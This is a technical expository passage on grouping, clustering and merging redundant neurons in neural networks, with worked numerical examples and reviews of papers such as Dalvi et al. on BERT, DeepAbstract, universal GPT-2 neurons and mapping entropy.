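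### What the patterns discard

A signature records whether a neuron is active on each input, but not how strongly. On the inputs (1, 3), (3, 1) and (−1, −1), the neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) both have the signature 110, but their activations are 1, 3, 0 and 3, 1, 0 respectively. Each responds most strongly to the input that the other responds to weakly. Researchers often describe a neuron from the inputs that activate it most strongly, and this method would give these two neurons different descriptions.

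For ReLU neurons, using more inputs can make up for this loss, since a signature on every possible input would lose only the neuron's scale. This is not true for the activation functions that most current language models use. Kutomanov acknowledges that functions such as GELU may require revising the theory.

GELU and Swish (also called SiLU) are smooth approximations of ReLU. Swish is z/(1 + e^(−z)). *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains that these functions shrink small inputs instead of setting them to zero, so there is no natural "off". *The Space Between* (2025) extends on/off patterns to other functions by writing a one wherever the output is positive, but a layer's patterns then no longer correspond to regions where the network is linear. The patterns also become a poor guide to what each neuron contributes. A Swish neuron with a weighted sum of 0.1 outputs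 about 0.05 and counts as on, while one with a sum of −1 outputs about −0.27 and counts as off, although its output is about five times as large in magnitude.

Matching signatures do not prove that two smooth neurons are equivalent up to a factor, even if they match on every possible input. For example, Swish(x) and Swish(2x) have the same sign for every x, but the second is about 2.4 times the first at x = 1 and about 0.9 times the first at x = −1.

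Gated neurons add a further difficulty. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used gated design is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is Swish(gate sum) × (input sum), and each sum can be positive or negative, giving four sign combinations. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows examples of each combination separately, because the same neuron can behave quite differently in each.

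One of Gerstner and Schütze's examples is a neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B whose outgoing weights favour the word "again". In 67.7% of cases, its gate sum was positive and its input sum negative, and the strongest activations usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In 17.34% of cases, both sums were negative, and the strongest activations often came where "again" was a correct or at least plausible next word. A signature based on the gate would mark the neuron as off in these cases, even though they help explain what it does. A signature based on the sign of the activation would do no better. Two negative sums give a positive product, as two positive sums do, so it would group these cases with the ones where both sums were positive, in which Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern.

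Recording both signs would give two bits per input, and hashing would still work on the longer rows. This would separate the four combinations but not fix the problem with Swish(x) and Swish(2x), since the gate still passes through Swish.

The method still suits some language models. The Nemotron-3 architecture, which *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts for its experiments, uses squared ReLU. This function has exact zeros, and doubling the weighted sum always multiplies a positive output by four, so the active region again determines the neuron up to a factor. But the same paper found that SwiGLU trained better and recommends it as the default for nGPT, a variant of the transformer. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found a smaller difference between plain ReLU and SiLU in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The final loss was about the same, and SiLU was slightly more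 accurate on tasks. For the smooth and gated neurons in most current models, a grouping method has to use the activations themselves, which rarely match exactly.

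## Grouping neurons that are similar but not identical

Researchers who group smooth or gated neurons have to allow some tolerance. For example, they might count two neurons as similar if their activations correlate at 0.85 or more. The exact relations are all transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), so they sort neurons into separate classes. Similarity within a tolerance lacks this property, so researchers also need a rule for forming groups from the similar pairs.

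A fifth neuron in the running example, e = ReLU(x − 2), has activations 0, 0, 0, 1 on the sample −2, −1, 2, 3. Neuron c correlates with a at 0.99 and with e at 0.87, but a and e correlate at only 0.78. With a cut-off of 0.85, c is similar to both a and e, but a and e are not similar to each other.

### How far similarity carries over

If neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.62. The correlation between two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors after subtracting each neuron's mean. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees. The angle between A and C can't exceed the sum of the other two angles, so it is at most 51.7 degrees, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.62.

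A post on the forum LessWrong, *when is correlation transitive*, proves the general bound. If A and B correlate at r and B and C at s, the correlation of A and C lies between

rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

For r = s = 0.9 this is 0.81 ± 0.19. The correlation between neurons a and e is exactly at the lower limit, because c's activation on every sample input is the average of a's and e's. In longer chains, the correlation between the first and last neurons can be even lower. In a chain of five neurons, each correlating at 0.9 with the next, it can be −0.23.

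These are worst cases. The same post shows that for vectors pointing in random directions, the expected correlation of A and C is the product rs, here 0.81. But neurons are not random vectors, and polysemantic neurons can easily produce the worst case. Suppose a sample of a million images contains 1,000 cat faces and 1,000 car fronts. Neuron A has activation 1 on the cats, C on the cars, and B on both, and all three have activation 0 otherwise. B then correlates with each of the others at about 0.71, while A and C correlate at about zero. For positive r and s, the bound guarantees a positive correlation between A and C only when r² + s² exceeds 1. If r and s are equal, each must therefore exceed 1/√2, which is also about 0.71.

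### Correlation, cosine and Euclidean distance

Researchers also compare activation vectors by cosine similarity without subtracting the means, or by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). The three measures give different results even on the running example.

| Pair | Correlation | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 3.61 |
| a and c | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.41 |
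| a and e | 0.78 | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| a and d | −0.87 | 0 | 4.24 |

Euclidean distance places a closer to c and e than to b, even though b is an exact copy of a up to a scaling factor. The scale of a ReLU neuron is arbitrary, so Euclidean distance makes sense here only after every activation vector is rescaled to the same length. It then ranks pairs from most to least similar in the same order as cosine similarity.

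A cosine of 1 means that one neuron is a positive multiple of the other on the sample. A correlation of 1 also allows a constant offset. On the inputs 2, 3 and 5, a and c correlate perfectly because c = a − 1 for all three. The next layer's bias could absorb that constant, but only for inputs that activate both neurons.

Subtracting cosine similarity or correlation from 1 does not give a true distance, because the result can violate the triangle inequality. Cook (2023), in *Cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality*, points out that the angle between vectors satisfies the inequality even though the cosine does not. Many researchers use 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation. Dubrovskiy (2022), in *Quasi-Triangle Inequality for Absolute Correlation Distance*, proves that this measure satisfies a weaker rule, in which the distance from A to C is at most twice the sum of the distances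 from A to B and from B to C, and that 2 is the smallest factor that works. For example, if A to B and B to C are each 0.1, A to C can be 0.38.

Because the distance 1 − |r| uses the absolute value of the correlation, two units with a strong negative correlation count as similar. That suits a researcher who only wants to know whether one unit's activation predicts another's. But the distance between a and d is then only 0.13, even though no input activates both.

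### Rules for forming groups

Agglomerative clustering starts with every neuron in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups, stopping when the closest two are further apart than a threshold. The results depend on how the distance between groups is defined. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, complete linkage uses the largest, and average linkage uses the mean over all such pairs.

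With 1 − r as the distance and a threshold of 0.15, single linkage groups a, b, c and e together because e is within 0.15 of c. Complete and average linkage leave e out. At a threshold of 0.2, average linkage includes e because its mean distance to the other three is 0.19, even though its distance from a is 0.22. Of the three methods, only complete linkage guarantees that every pair in a group is within the threshold.

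With absolute correlations, average linkage adds d to the group of a, b and c at a mean distance of 0.147, before it adds e. A threshold of 0.15 therefore puts d in the group, even though d is active only when a, b and c are off, and leaves out e, which is active only when they are on.

In *Correlation clustering*, Bansal, Blum and Chawla label every pair of items "similar" or "different" and look for the grouping that violates the fewest labels. With a cut-off of 0.85, neuron c is similar to both a and e, but a and e are different from each other. Grouping all three together, only a with c, or only c with e violates one label each. Adding b, a duplicate of a, makes it best to group a, b and c together and leave e alone, so a duplicate can determine how the neurons near it are grouped.

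Bansal and colleagues' formulation does not require choosing the number of groups or a distance threshold, as a later paper by Demaine notes, but someone still has to decide which pairs to label as similar. The problem is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method for solving it exactly.

### Dalvi and colleagues on BERT and XLNet

The best-known claim that most units in a language model are redundant comes from Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They studied two small language models, BERT-base and XLNet-base. They use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a layer's output vector, not an MLP neuron. Each model has 9,984 of these neurons, with 768 in each of 13 layers (counting the input embedding).

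For the general analysis, they recorded every unit's activations on about 44,000 tokens of newspaper text and computed the correlation r between every pair of units. They clustered the units by average linkage, using 1 − |r| as the distance, and kept one unit at random from each cluster. They call this correlation clustering, but it is not the problem that Bansal and colleagues posed under that name. Other algorithms, including k-means, gave them similar clusters.

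To test whether the discarded units mattered, Dalvi and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the kept units' activations for each of eleven tasks. Four tasks involved tagging words, for instance with their part of speech, and seven involved classifying or comparing sentences. They report that at a threshold of 0.7, they could remove 85% of BERT's units and 92% of XLNet's without any loss in average accuracy. BERT's probes averaged 88.2% with the reduced set and 88.3% with all the units.

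The gap between the two models comes from averaging over different sets of tasks. BERT's figure covers all eleven tasks, with an average of 1,488 units remaining, while XLNet's covers only the four tagging tasks, with an average of 830. Averaged over all eleven, XLNet kept about 1,514 units, also a reduction of 85%. On the tagging tasks alone, BERT kept about 792, a reduction of 92%. After the reduction, BERT's score on judging how similar two sentences are fell from 89.5% to 87.8%, while its accuracy on one of the tagging tasks rose from 89.8% to 91.6%.

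A threshold of 0.7 lets two units share a cluster when they correlate at only 0.3, which means one accounts for 9% of the other's variance. Some pairs may correlate even less, since average linkage limits only the mean. A correlation of 0.3 over 44,000 tokens is unlikely to be due to chance, but units that correlate this weakly are far from duplicates. "Redundant" here means that a probe can do without the unit, because the remaining units together carry enough of the information the probe needs. The experiment did not remove the units from the model itself, which might not work without them.

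Dalvi and colleagues' results also suggest that clustering contributed little. They trained probes on single layers without clustering. Each probe used the 768 units in one of the thirteen layers, which left out more than nine tenths of the units. Probes on BERT's layer 6 matched or beat those on the clustered set on all four tagging tasks, and probes on layer 12 did so on six of the seven sentence tasks.

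### Residual connections

BERT's residual stream may explain much of the correlation, because a coordinate in one layer is the same coordinate in the layer below plus an update. Suppose that every update is uncorrelated with what came before and has a quarter of the variance of the original coordinate. The coordinate then correlates at 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, between the first two layers. After twelve updates its variance has quadrupled, and the first and last versions still correlate at 1/√4 = 0.5, comfortably above 0.3. (BERT also renormalises the stream, which would change these figures somewhat.)

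If each coordinate formed a cluster with its versions in later layers, there would be 768 clusters, and keeping one unit from each would remove twelve thirteenths of the units, or 92.3%. That is close to what Dalvi and colleagues found on the tagging tasks. The match suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it, because they examined the clusters' contents only at the stricter threshold of 0.3, where about 95% of clusters contained units from a single layer or neighbouring layers.

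Dalvi and colleagues suggest compressing models by making layers narrower instead of removing layers. But if the clusters mostly contain one coordinate repeated across layers, there is little duplication within each layer, and so little reason to make layers narrower.

### Matching neurons across models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used correlation more strictly, to test whether networks trained from different random starting weights develop the same MLP neurons. They recorded neuron activations in five versions of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one version, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations.

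With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match can look good by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the other models' neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

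This is consistent with the 85% figure, because a neuron can have many near copies within its own model and none in another. Gurnee and colleagues found near copies among the universal neurons, including 105 that respond to the token marking the start of a text. But when they compared the neurons' weights, they found very few literal duplicates. They consider several explanations and think the weights best support two. The neurons may respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones, or they may detect the same feature with independent errors, which would make their combined output more reliable.

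If the first explanation is right, correlation is a poor measure of duplication. Suppose two neurons have activation 1 on the same 1,000 tokens out of 100 million, and one also has activation 1 on 100 tokens of an unrelated kind. They correlate at about 0.95, so even a strict threshold would group them, although only one responds to the second kind of token. Gurnee and colleagues found milder real cases, in which near copies for the same word responded differently when the word was capitalised or appeared inside a longer word.

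Gurnee and colleagues suspected that universal neurons become rarer in larger models but had too few models to tell. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* on four families of language models with up to about 30 billion parameters. They paired two neurons from different models when each was the other's most correlated counterpart. The number of pairs grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have three to five times as many matched neurons, so the matched share would fall to between a third and a half of the smaller model's. When they shuffled one model's inputs so that the activations no longer lined up, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained.

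Mutual matching avoids the problem of transitivity because each neuron gets at most one partner. For the same reason, it can't reveal duplicates. If one model has two near copies of a neuron and the other model has only one, at most one of the two copies is matched. Mutual matching also sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match without being very similar.

### Cells in the retina

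Neuroscientists face the same problem with biological neurons, which they usually classify by choosing which features of a response matter. Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2002), in *An information theoretic approach to the functional classification of neurons*, avoided choosing such features. They recorded 21 cells in a salamander's retina during 100 repeats of a 20-second flickering light. They defined the distance between two cells as the information, in bits, that a single response gives about which cell produced it, averaged over the stimulus. The distance is 0 if the cells always respond alike and 1 if a single response always tells them apart. To group the cells, they repeatedly merged the two closest cells or groups, pooling their responses each time.

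By traditional criteria, 19 of the 21 cells belong to a single type that responds quickly when the light dims. The clustering divided these 19 into at least five subclasses, though without sharp boundaries. Schneidman and colleagues then split each cell's 100 repeats into two halves, treated the halves as separate cells and clustered again. Each half's nearest neighbour was the other half of the same cell, so even cells within one subclass differed by more than their own variability. For more than 80% of all pairs of cells, about three spikes were enough to tell the two apart.

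A group can therefore be a useful summary even when no two of its members are interchangeable. Artificial neurons usually give the same activation whenever an input is repeated, so the split-half test does not transfer directly, but a researcher could split the inputs instead and check whether both halves produce the same groups. For on/off signatures without noise, each input contributes 1 bit to the distance if the two neurons differ on it and 0 if they agree, so the average is the fraction of inputs on which they differ. This fraction does obey the triangle inequality. For example, if A and B differ on 1% of inputs, and B and C on 1%, then A and C differ on at most 2%.

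### Grouping neurons that work together

Recent work on language models often groups neurons by what they are used for. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, applied this approach to Llama 3.1 8B. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated each neuron's influence on the model's top prediction by multiplying its activation by the gradient, and kept the five most influential neurons per layer. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a community-detection algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups. Two neurons that are each used with a third may not be used with each other, so the algorithm needs a setting for how finely to divide the network. Shilov and colleagues ran it at six settings and pooled the results.

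They tested the groups by ablation on new prompts. On 10.3% of these prompts, some group of at most 128 neurons was necessary for the prediction and nearly sufficient to preserve it when almost all the other MLP neurons in at least one of the group's layers were ablated. A random baseline reached 3%.

One group contains six neurons in six different layers that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues ablated the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that are almost always influential, and then removed the six in every combination. They measured how far the model's next-word probabilities diverged from the original, where 0 means no change. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons present, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular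 neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Neurons grouped this way may be partly interchangeable or individually indispensable, and we can't tell which from group membership alone. Even the interchangeable ones can't be merged simply by adding their outgoing weights, because they are in different layers and write to the residual stream at different points.

Both this method and ordinary clustering assign each neuron to one group at a time, which doesn't suit a neuron that responds to two different things. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in image classifiers by dividing the image patches that most strongly activate each neuron into sets of similar patches, then grouping neurons that share a similar set. The neuron for cats and cars would share one set with the cat neuron and another with the car neuron, so its resemblance to both would no longer suggest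 that the cat and car neurons resemble each other.

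## Choosing a representative and merging the rest

Once researchers have sorted neurons into groups, they can keep one neuron from each group and use it in place of the others. How well this works depends on how closely the activations of the neurons in a group match. If they match only roughly, it also depends on which neuron the researchers keep.

### Merging neurons with equal activations

As we saw earlier, merging functionally equivalent neurons preserves the output on every input. The same argument works one input at a time, so it also covers neurons that are equal only on the sample. If neurons u and v in the same layer have outgoing weights p and q to some neuron in the next layer, then on any input where u(x) = v(x) they contribute

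p·u(x) + q·v(x) = (p + q)·u(x).

Deleting v and giving u the outgoing weight p + q therefore does not change what the next layer receives, so the final output stays the same on that input.

Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) prove this result in *DeepAbstract* and call it a sanity check. The argument works for any nonlinear function, but it guarantees an unchanged output only on inputs where the merged neurons have equal values. For example, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(2x − 2) are equal on the inputs −2, −1 and 2. If both have outgoing weight 1, merging them into 2a preserves the output on those inputs, but at x = 3 the original output is 3 + 4 = 7 and the merged output is 6.

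For proportional neurons, we use the rescaled weight p + λq instead of p + q. In the running example, b = 2a, so a readout (a weighted sum that the next layer computes) of 3a + 5b becomes 3a + 10a = 13a. Both versions give 26 at x = 2. Keeping b instead gives 6.5b, which is also 26. When the match is exact, we can therefore keep either neuron without changing the output, if we rescale the weights. Adding the weights without rescaling, as Ashok and colleagues do, would give 8a, or 16 at x = 2.

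*Neuron Merging* (2020) applies the same idea to whole layers. It uses a scaling matrix to record how much of each removed neuron to add to each remaining one, then multiplies that matrix into the next layer's weights. For ReLU neurons, the matrix entries can't be negative, for the same reason that λ has to be positive.

### When only the on/off patterns match

Neurons a and c = ReLU(x − 1) have the same on/off signature on the sample −2, −1, 2, 3, but merging them changes the output. If the next layer computes 3a + 4c, replacing this with 7a gives 14 instead of 10 at x = 2, and 21 instead of 17 at x = 3. Kutomanov's on/off groups are meant for comparing layers and do not by themselves justify merging.

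A scale factor reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The multiple of a that best fits c on the sample by least squares is (8/13)a. Replacing c with this multiple makes the readout about 5.46a, which gives 10.9 and 16.4 instead of the original 10 and 17.

Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, use a scale factor of this kind and also correct the next layer's bias. They merge two neurons only if their activations correlate at 0.99 or more and their on/off patterns differ on few inputs. Neurons a and c correlate at 0.986, just below the threshold, so they would not be merged. The printed formula for the on/off test counts the inputs on which both ReLU activations are at least zero. This is true of every input, so the test as printed never prevents a merge.

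### How DeepAbstract forms groups

Ashok and colleagues wanted smaller networks that would be easier to verify, meaning that a program could prove facts about their outputs. Their method handles one layer at a time, starting with the first hidden layer:

1. Run the sample through the network, including any merges already made in earlier layers, and record each neuron's activation vector.
2. Divide the vectors into k clusters with k-means, which looks for the grouping that minimizes the squared distances between the vectors and the average of their cluster (its centroid).
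3. In each cluster, keep the neuron nearest the centroid as the representative.
4. Add the outgoing weights of the other members to the representative's and delete those members.

For each layer in turn, a binary search finds the smallest number of clusters, k, that keeps the network's accuracy above a chosen threshold.

The second step can separate neurons that are exact multiples of each other, as the running example shows. With k = 3, k-means groups a with c and leaves b and d = ReLU(−x) in separate clusters, because a is closer to c than to its double, b. Since a and c are equally far from their centroid, a readout of 3a + 4c becomes either 7a or 7c, depending on how the method breaks the tie. The result is worse with k = 2. The clusters are {b} and {a, c, d}, so d shares a representative with two neurons that are never active when it is. Ashok and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean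 distance ignores linear relationships between activation vectors.

### The error bound

Merging neurons that are only similar introduces an error, which later layers can amplify. Let err be the vector of differences between the merged and original activations in one layer, W the matrix of weights to the next layer, and ε the vector of distances between the next layer's neurons and their representatives. Ashok and colleagues show that, on every sample input, the error in the next layer satisfies

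|err(next)| ≤ |W·err| + ε.

The first term is the error passed on from the current layer, and the second is the new error from merging neurons in the next layer. Applying the inequality layer by layer gives a bound on the output error. In practice we know only the sizes of the earlier errors, not their signs, so a safe calculation has to use the absolute values of the weights. Otherwise two errors might appear to cancel when they add up.

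For the merge of 3a + 4c into 7a, the distance between a and c is √2, so the bound on the output error is 4·√2, or about 5.7. The actual error is 4 at both x = 2 and x = 3. The bound is loose because the Euclidean distance combines the differences across the whole sample, while the error on any one input depends only on the difference at that input. Two neurons that differ by 0.01 on each of 10,000 inputs are 1 apart in Euclidean distance, a hundred times their difference on any one input.

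### Results on handwritten digits

Ashok and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, allowing test accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point. All the networks below had six hidden layers. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Neurons per layer | Neurons removed | Neurons left in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7% | about 283 |
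| 100 | 13.3% | about 520 |
| 200 | 30.2% | about 838 |
| 300 | 39.9% | about 1,082 |
| 1,000 | 61.7% | about 2,298 |

The method could remove a larger share of neurons from wider networks. Depth mattered much less. With 100 neurons per layer, the share stayed between 13.3% and 21.2% for networks of three to six hidden layers.

Ashok and colleagues conjecture that each layer needs some minimum number of neurons, whatever its original width. The table does not show such a minimum, because the number of neurons left keeps rising with the original width. But the search may have stopped early, since the widest network lost only 0.01 points of accuracy, far less than the limit. In another test, which let accuracy fall to about 95%, the last three hidden layers shrank to around 30 neurons each in networks that started with 50 to 500 neurons per layer. That fits the conjecture better, at least for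 later layers.

These figures measure redundancy by accuracy alone, but two networks with the same accuracy can still classify individual images differently. The experiments also do not compare the results with random groups of the same sizes, so it is unclear how much of the reduction depends on finding similar neurons.

### Transferring proofs to the original network

Ashok and colleagues wanted to prove local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image if it gives the same label to every image within a certain distance of it, measured pixel by pixel. They used DeepPoly, a program that calculates lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value over all these images. If the lower bound for one label's score is above the upper bounds for all the others, the label cannot change.

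DeepPoly runs faster on a merged network, but a proof about the merged network does not automatically hold for the original. To transfer the proof, Ashok and colleagues widened the bounds by each neuron's distance from its representative and checked whether the label was still certain. On a network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes.

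| Neurons removed from layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Share of all hidden neurons | Images with a transferred proof |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3% | 195 |
| 25, 25, 100, 100 | 13.9% | 190 |
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 |

At a reduction of 14.7%, the whole process took 36 minutes, a quarter less than before. At 19.4%, DeepPoly could still prove that the merged network was robust for 196 images, but the widened bounds were too loose to transfer any proofs. The position of the merged neurons mattered as well as their number. Removing ten more neurons from layer 3 (counting the input as layer 1) reduced the number of transferred proofs by five, while removing 25 more from layer 4 did not reduce it. The method could remove 39.9% of the neurons from a network of this size under the accuracy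 test, so the standard for a transferred proof is much stricter.

The theorem meant to justify the transfer is false. Ashok and colleagues measure the distance between a neuron and its representative only on the sample, but their proof wrongly uses it as a limit on how far the two can differ on every altered input. For example, a and b are both off on the sample −2, −1, so their distance is 0 and the method merges them, replacing a + b with 2a. If the input −1 can change by up to 2, it can reach x = 1, where the merged network outputs 2 and the original outputs 3, although the theorem's bound on the difference is 0.

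An error of this kind can lead to a false proof that a network's label stays the same. Suppose a + b is the score for one label and the other label always scores 2.5. In the merged network, the first score never exceeds 2 on the allowed inputs, so the network always outputs the second label. Transferring the proof would certify the original network as robust, but at x = 1 the original network gives the first label a score of 3 and outputs that label.

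A second theorem, which bounds the combined error from merging and from altering the input, fails for a different reason. It multiplies the weight matrices without taking absolute values, so positive and negative weights can cancel. For an output of a − c, with nothing merged, it gives a bound of 0, yet the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. Taking absolute values would give a valid bound of 2.

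At least 192 of the 195 robustness results are true, because DeepPoly had proved 197 of the 200 directly on the original network. But the transfer does not prove the 195 results, because a valid transfer needs distances that hold over the whole region of altered inputs. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) obtain such bounds before merging any neurons.

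### Which member to keep

Kutomanov keeps the member with the smallest index, Dalvi and colleagues keep one at random, and Ashok and colleagues keep the one nearest the centroid. For exact duplicates these rules are equally good. For a looser group, we can work out how much the choice matters. Let m be the group's centroid and V the average squared distance of the members from it. If we keep member r, the average squared distance of the members from r is

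V + |r − m|².

Averaged over all choices of r, the second term is also V, so keeping a random member gives an expected error of 2V. Keeping the member nearest the centroid always does at least as well as this average. For example, on the sample −2, −1, 2, 3, the centroid of a, c and e = ReLU(x − 2) is exactly c, so keeping c gives an error of V = 4/3. A random choice gives 8/3 on average, and the smallest-index rule, which keeps a, gives 10/3.

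This calculation ignores the outgoing weights. If the readout is 10a + c + e, it equals 33 at x = 3. Merging everything into c gives 24, while merging into a gives 36, which is closer because a accounts for most of the output. The representative should therefore be close to the members with large outgoing weights.

The representative can also be a new neuron. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (Kuniya and Ohkubo, 2026) builds one for each group. It first averages the members' activations, giving more weight to members with larger outgoing weights. The sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, has an inverse, so the method can compute the weighted sum that would produce the average activation. It then uses least squares to find the incoming weights and bias that come closest to this sum on 10,000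 inputs. ReLU has no inverse because it turns every negative sum into zero.

On MNIST, the most accurate version grouped neurons by their weights and used activations only to build the representatives. Grouping by activations worked less well when few neurons remained. Even random noise was good enough as input for building representatives, but it was poor for forming groups. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, followed the same pattern with smaller differences.

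### Choosing the kept neurons together

Picking one neuron per group assumes that each discarded neuron has a single good substitute. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) drops this assumption. Its method keeps some neurons and replaces each of the others with the weighted combination of kept neurons that best fits its activations on the sample. In the running example, c equals (a + e)/2 on all four inputs, so a readout of 4c can become 2a + 2e. As before, the replacement is exact only on the sample. At x = 1, the original gives 0 and the replacement gives 2.

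Finding the best set to keep is computationally hard, so Chau and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The greedy method repeatedly removes the neuron whose loss increases the total fitting error least. The faster method keeps the neurons whose activations vary most. Here is what the different rules do when they have to keep two of the neurons a, b, c and d on the usual sample:

| Rule | Neurons kept |
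|---|---|
| Smallest index in each on/off group | a and d |
| Random member of each correlation cluster | d and one of a, b, c |
| Nearest to each k-means centroid | b and c |
| Highest variance | a and b |
| Greedy removal | d and either a or b |

The highest-variance rule keeps two copies of the same neuron and nothing that can replace d. Greedy removal avoids this because, once it has kept one copy, the other adds nothing. Real networks are less extreme than this example. On MNIST, Chau and colleagues found that the variance rule was only slightly less accurate than greedy removal and took about 1 second, compared with 47. Both gave more accurate networks than DeepAbstract at every level of reduction they compared.

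Chau and colleagues also found that merging neurons by their activations worked better than merging them by their weights. This seems to contradict Kuniya and Ohkubo, but the two results do not settle which is better for grouping, because the studies used different networks, weight-based methods and ways of building representatives. The weight-based method that Chau and colleagues tested groups neurons with nearly equal incoming weights and biases. It ignores outgoing weights, which Kuniya and Ohkubo's grouping takes into account. Chau and colleagues note that activation-based methods rely on later inputs resembling the sample. When they checked new images, the differences between neurons and their replacements were usually small, but for some neurons they exceeded the largest difference on the training images.

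### Mapping entropy

Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, choose the kept neurons by a method from the study of large biological molecules. They record only the sign of each activation, so each input produces a pattern across the whole layer. If we keep only some of the neurons, different patterns can become impossible to tell apart. The mapping entropy measures how much this distorts the record of how often each pattern occurs:

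S = Σ p(φ)·log[p(φ)/p̄(φ)].

Here p(φ) is the share of inputs with the full pattern φ, and p̄(φ) is the average share of all the observed patterns that match φ on the kept neurons. The best subset of a given size has the smallest S. The method uses neither labels nor the network's output.

On the inputs −2, −1, 0.5, 2, 3, the patterns of a, b, c and d (with ones for active neurons) are 0001 for two inputs, 1100 for one and 1110 for two. Keeping only a makes the last two patterns indistinguishable. Their shares are 0.2 and 0.4, but p̄ is 0.3 for both, which gives S = 0.034. Adding b leaves S unchanged, because b always has the same state as a. Adding c instead separates the two patterns and lowers S to 0. The pair a and c therefore has a lower mapping entropy than the duplicates a and b.

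However, S can also be 0 when the kept neurons lose information. If we remove the inputs −1 and 3, the three patterns are equally common, and sharing their total equally changes nothing, so every subset has S = 0, including a and b. The same happens in any layer where each input produces its own pattern, which is likely in a wide layer with a varied sample. Mele and colleagues tested layers of at most 30 neurons and left larger networks to future work.

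Mele and colleagues first tested their method on networks with known duplicates. A "teacher" network had two hidden neurons, and a "student" network had five copies of each. With exact copies, the best pair contained one copy of each teacher neuron. With slightly altered copies, whose weights still had a cosine similarity of about 0.995 with the teacher's, the best pair was two copies of the same neuron. For a student trained on the teacher's outputs, the method had to keep four neurons before the selection covered both teacher neurons equally. With five teacher neurons and 25 student neurons, it had to keep 15. Mele and colleagues point out that the method measures whether neurons are statistically distinguishable, so small differences between near copies count even if they hardly affect the output.

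Mele and colleagues then tested whether the selected neurons preserve accuracy. They trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart in randomly shifted images. When they kept between about 3 and 12 neurons, the selected subsets were usually much more accurate than most random subsets of the same size. With only two neurons every subset did poorly, and with many more than 12 the advantage disappeared. A second task, with artificial data, gave similar results. They deleted the other neurons without adding their outgoing weights to those of the kept neurons, and did not compare their selections with methods that use weights or labels. Mapping entropy therefore beats random choice in small layers, but we don't know whether it beats the greedy method or would still help after merging.

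### Different purposes need different representatives

The member nearest the centroid is a sensible choice for explaining a group because it is typical. Looking at the most distant member also helps, since a description that fits both is more likely to fit the rest. Kuniya and Ohkubo's constructed neurons are less useful for this purpose because they don't exist in the network under study. Subsets chosen for accuracy can also mislead. In Mele and colleagues' artificial task, the hidden neurons formed two types, either of which could separate the classes on its own. The selected subsets consisted almost entirely of one type, so a researcher who studied only those neurons could miss the other.

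For compression, the representative doesn't have to be typical or even one of the original neurons, as long as the smaller network's output stays close to the original's on the inputs it will receive. It therefore makes sense to choose the kept neurons together and refit their weights. Chau and colleagues also found that it helped to remove slightly too many neurons and then restore a few, guided by the inputs on which the two networks disagreed. Plate and colleagues wanted to make optimization problems containing a network faster to solve, so they aimed mainly to reduce the number of regions in which the network is linear, rather than the number of neurons. Their full method, which also removes neurons that are almost always off, cut the solving time for a fuel-production problem by 40 to 50%, with solutions within 1% of the reference.

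For verification, the best representative is the one that minimizes the largest possible output error over the whole region being verified, because a single bad input can invalidate a proof even when the average error is small. A neuron far from the centroid on the sample may be the better choice if its differences from the other members have a tighter proven bound.

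## What groups reveal about redundancy

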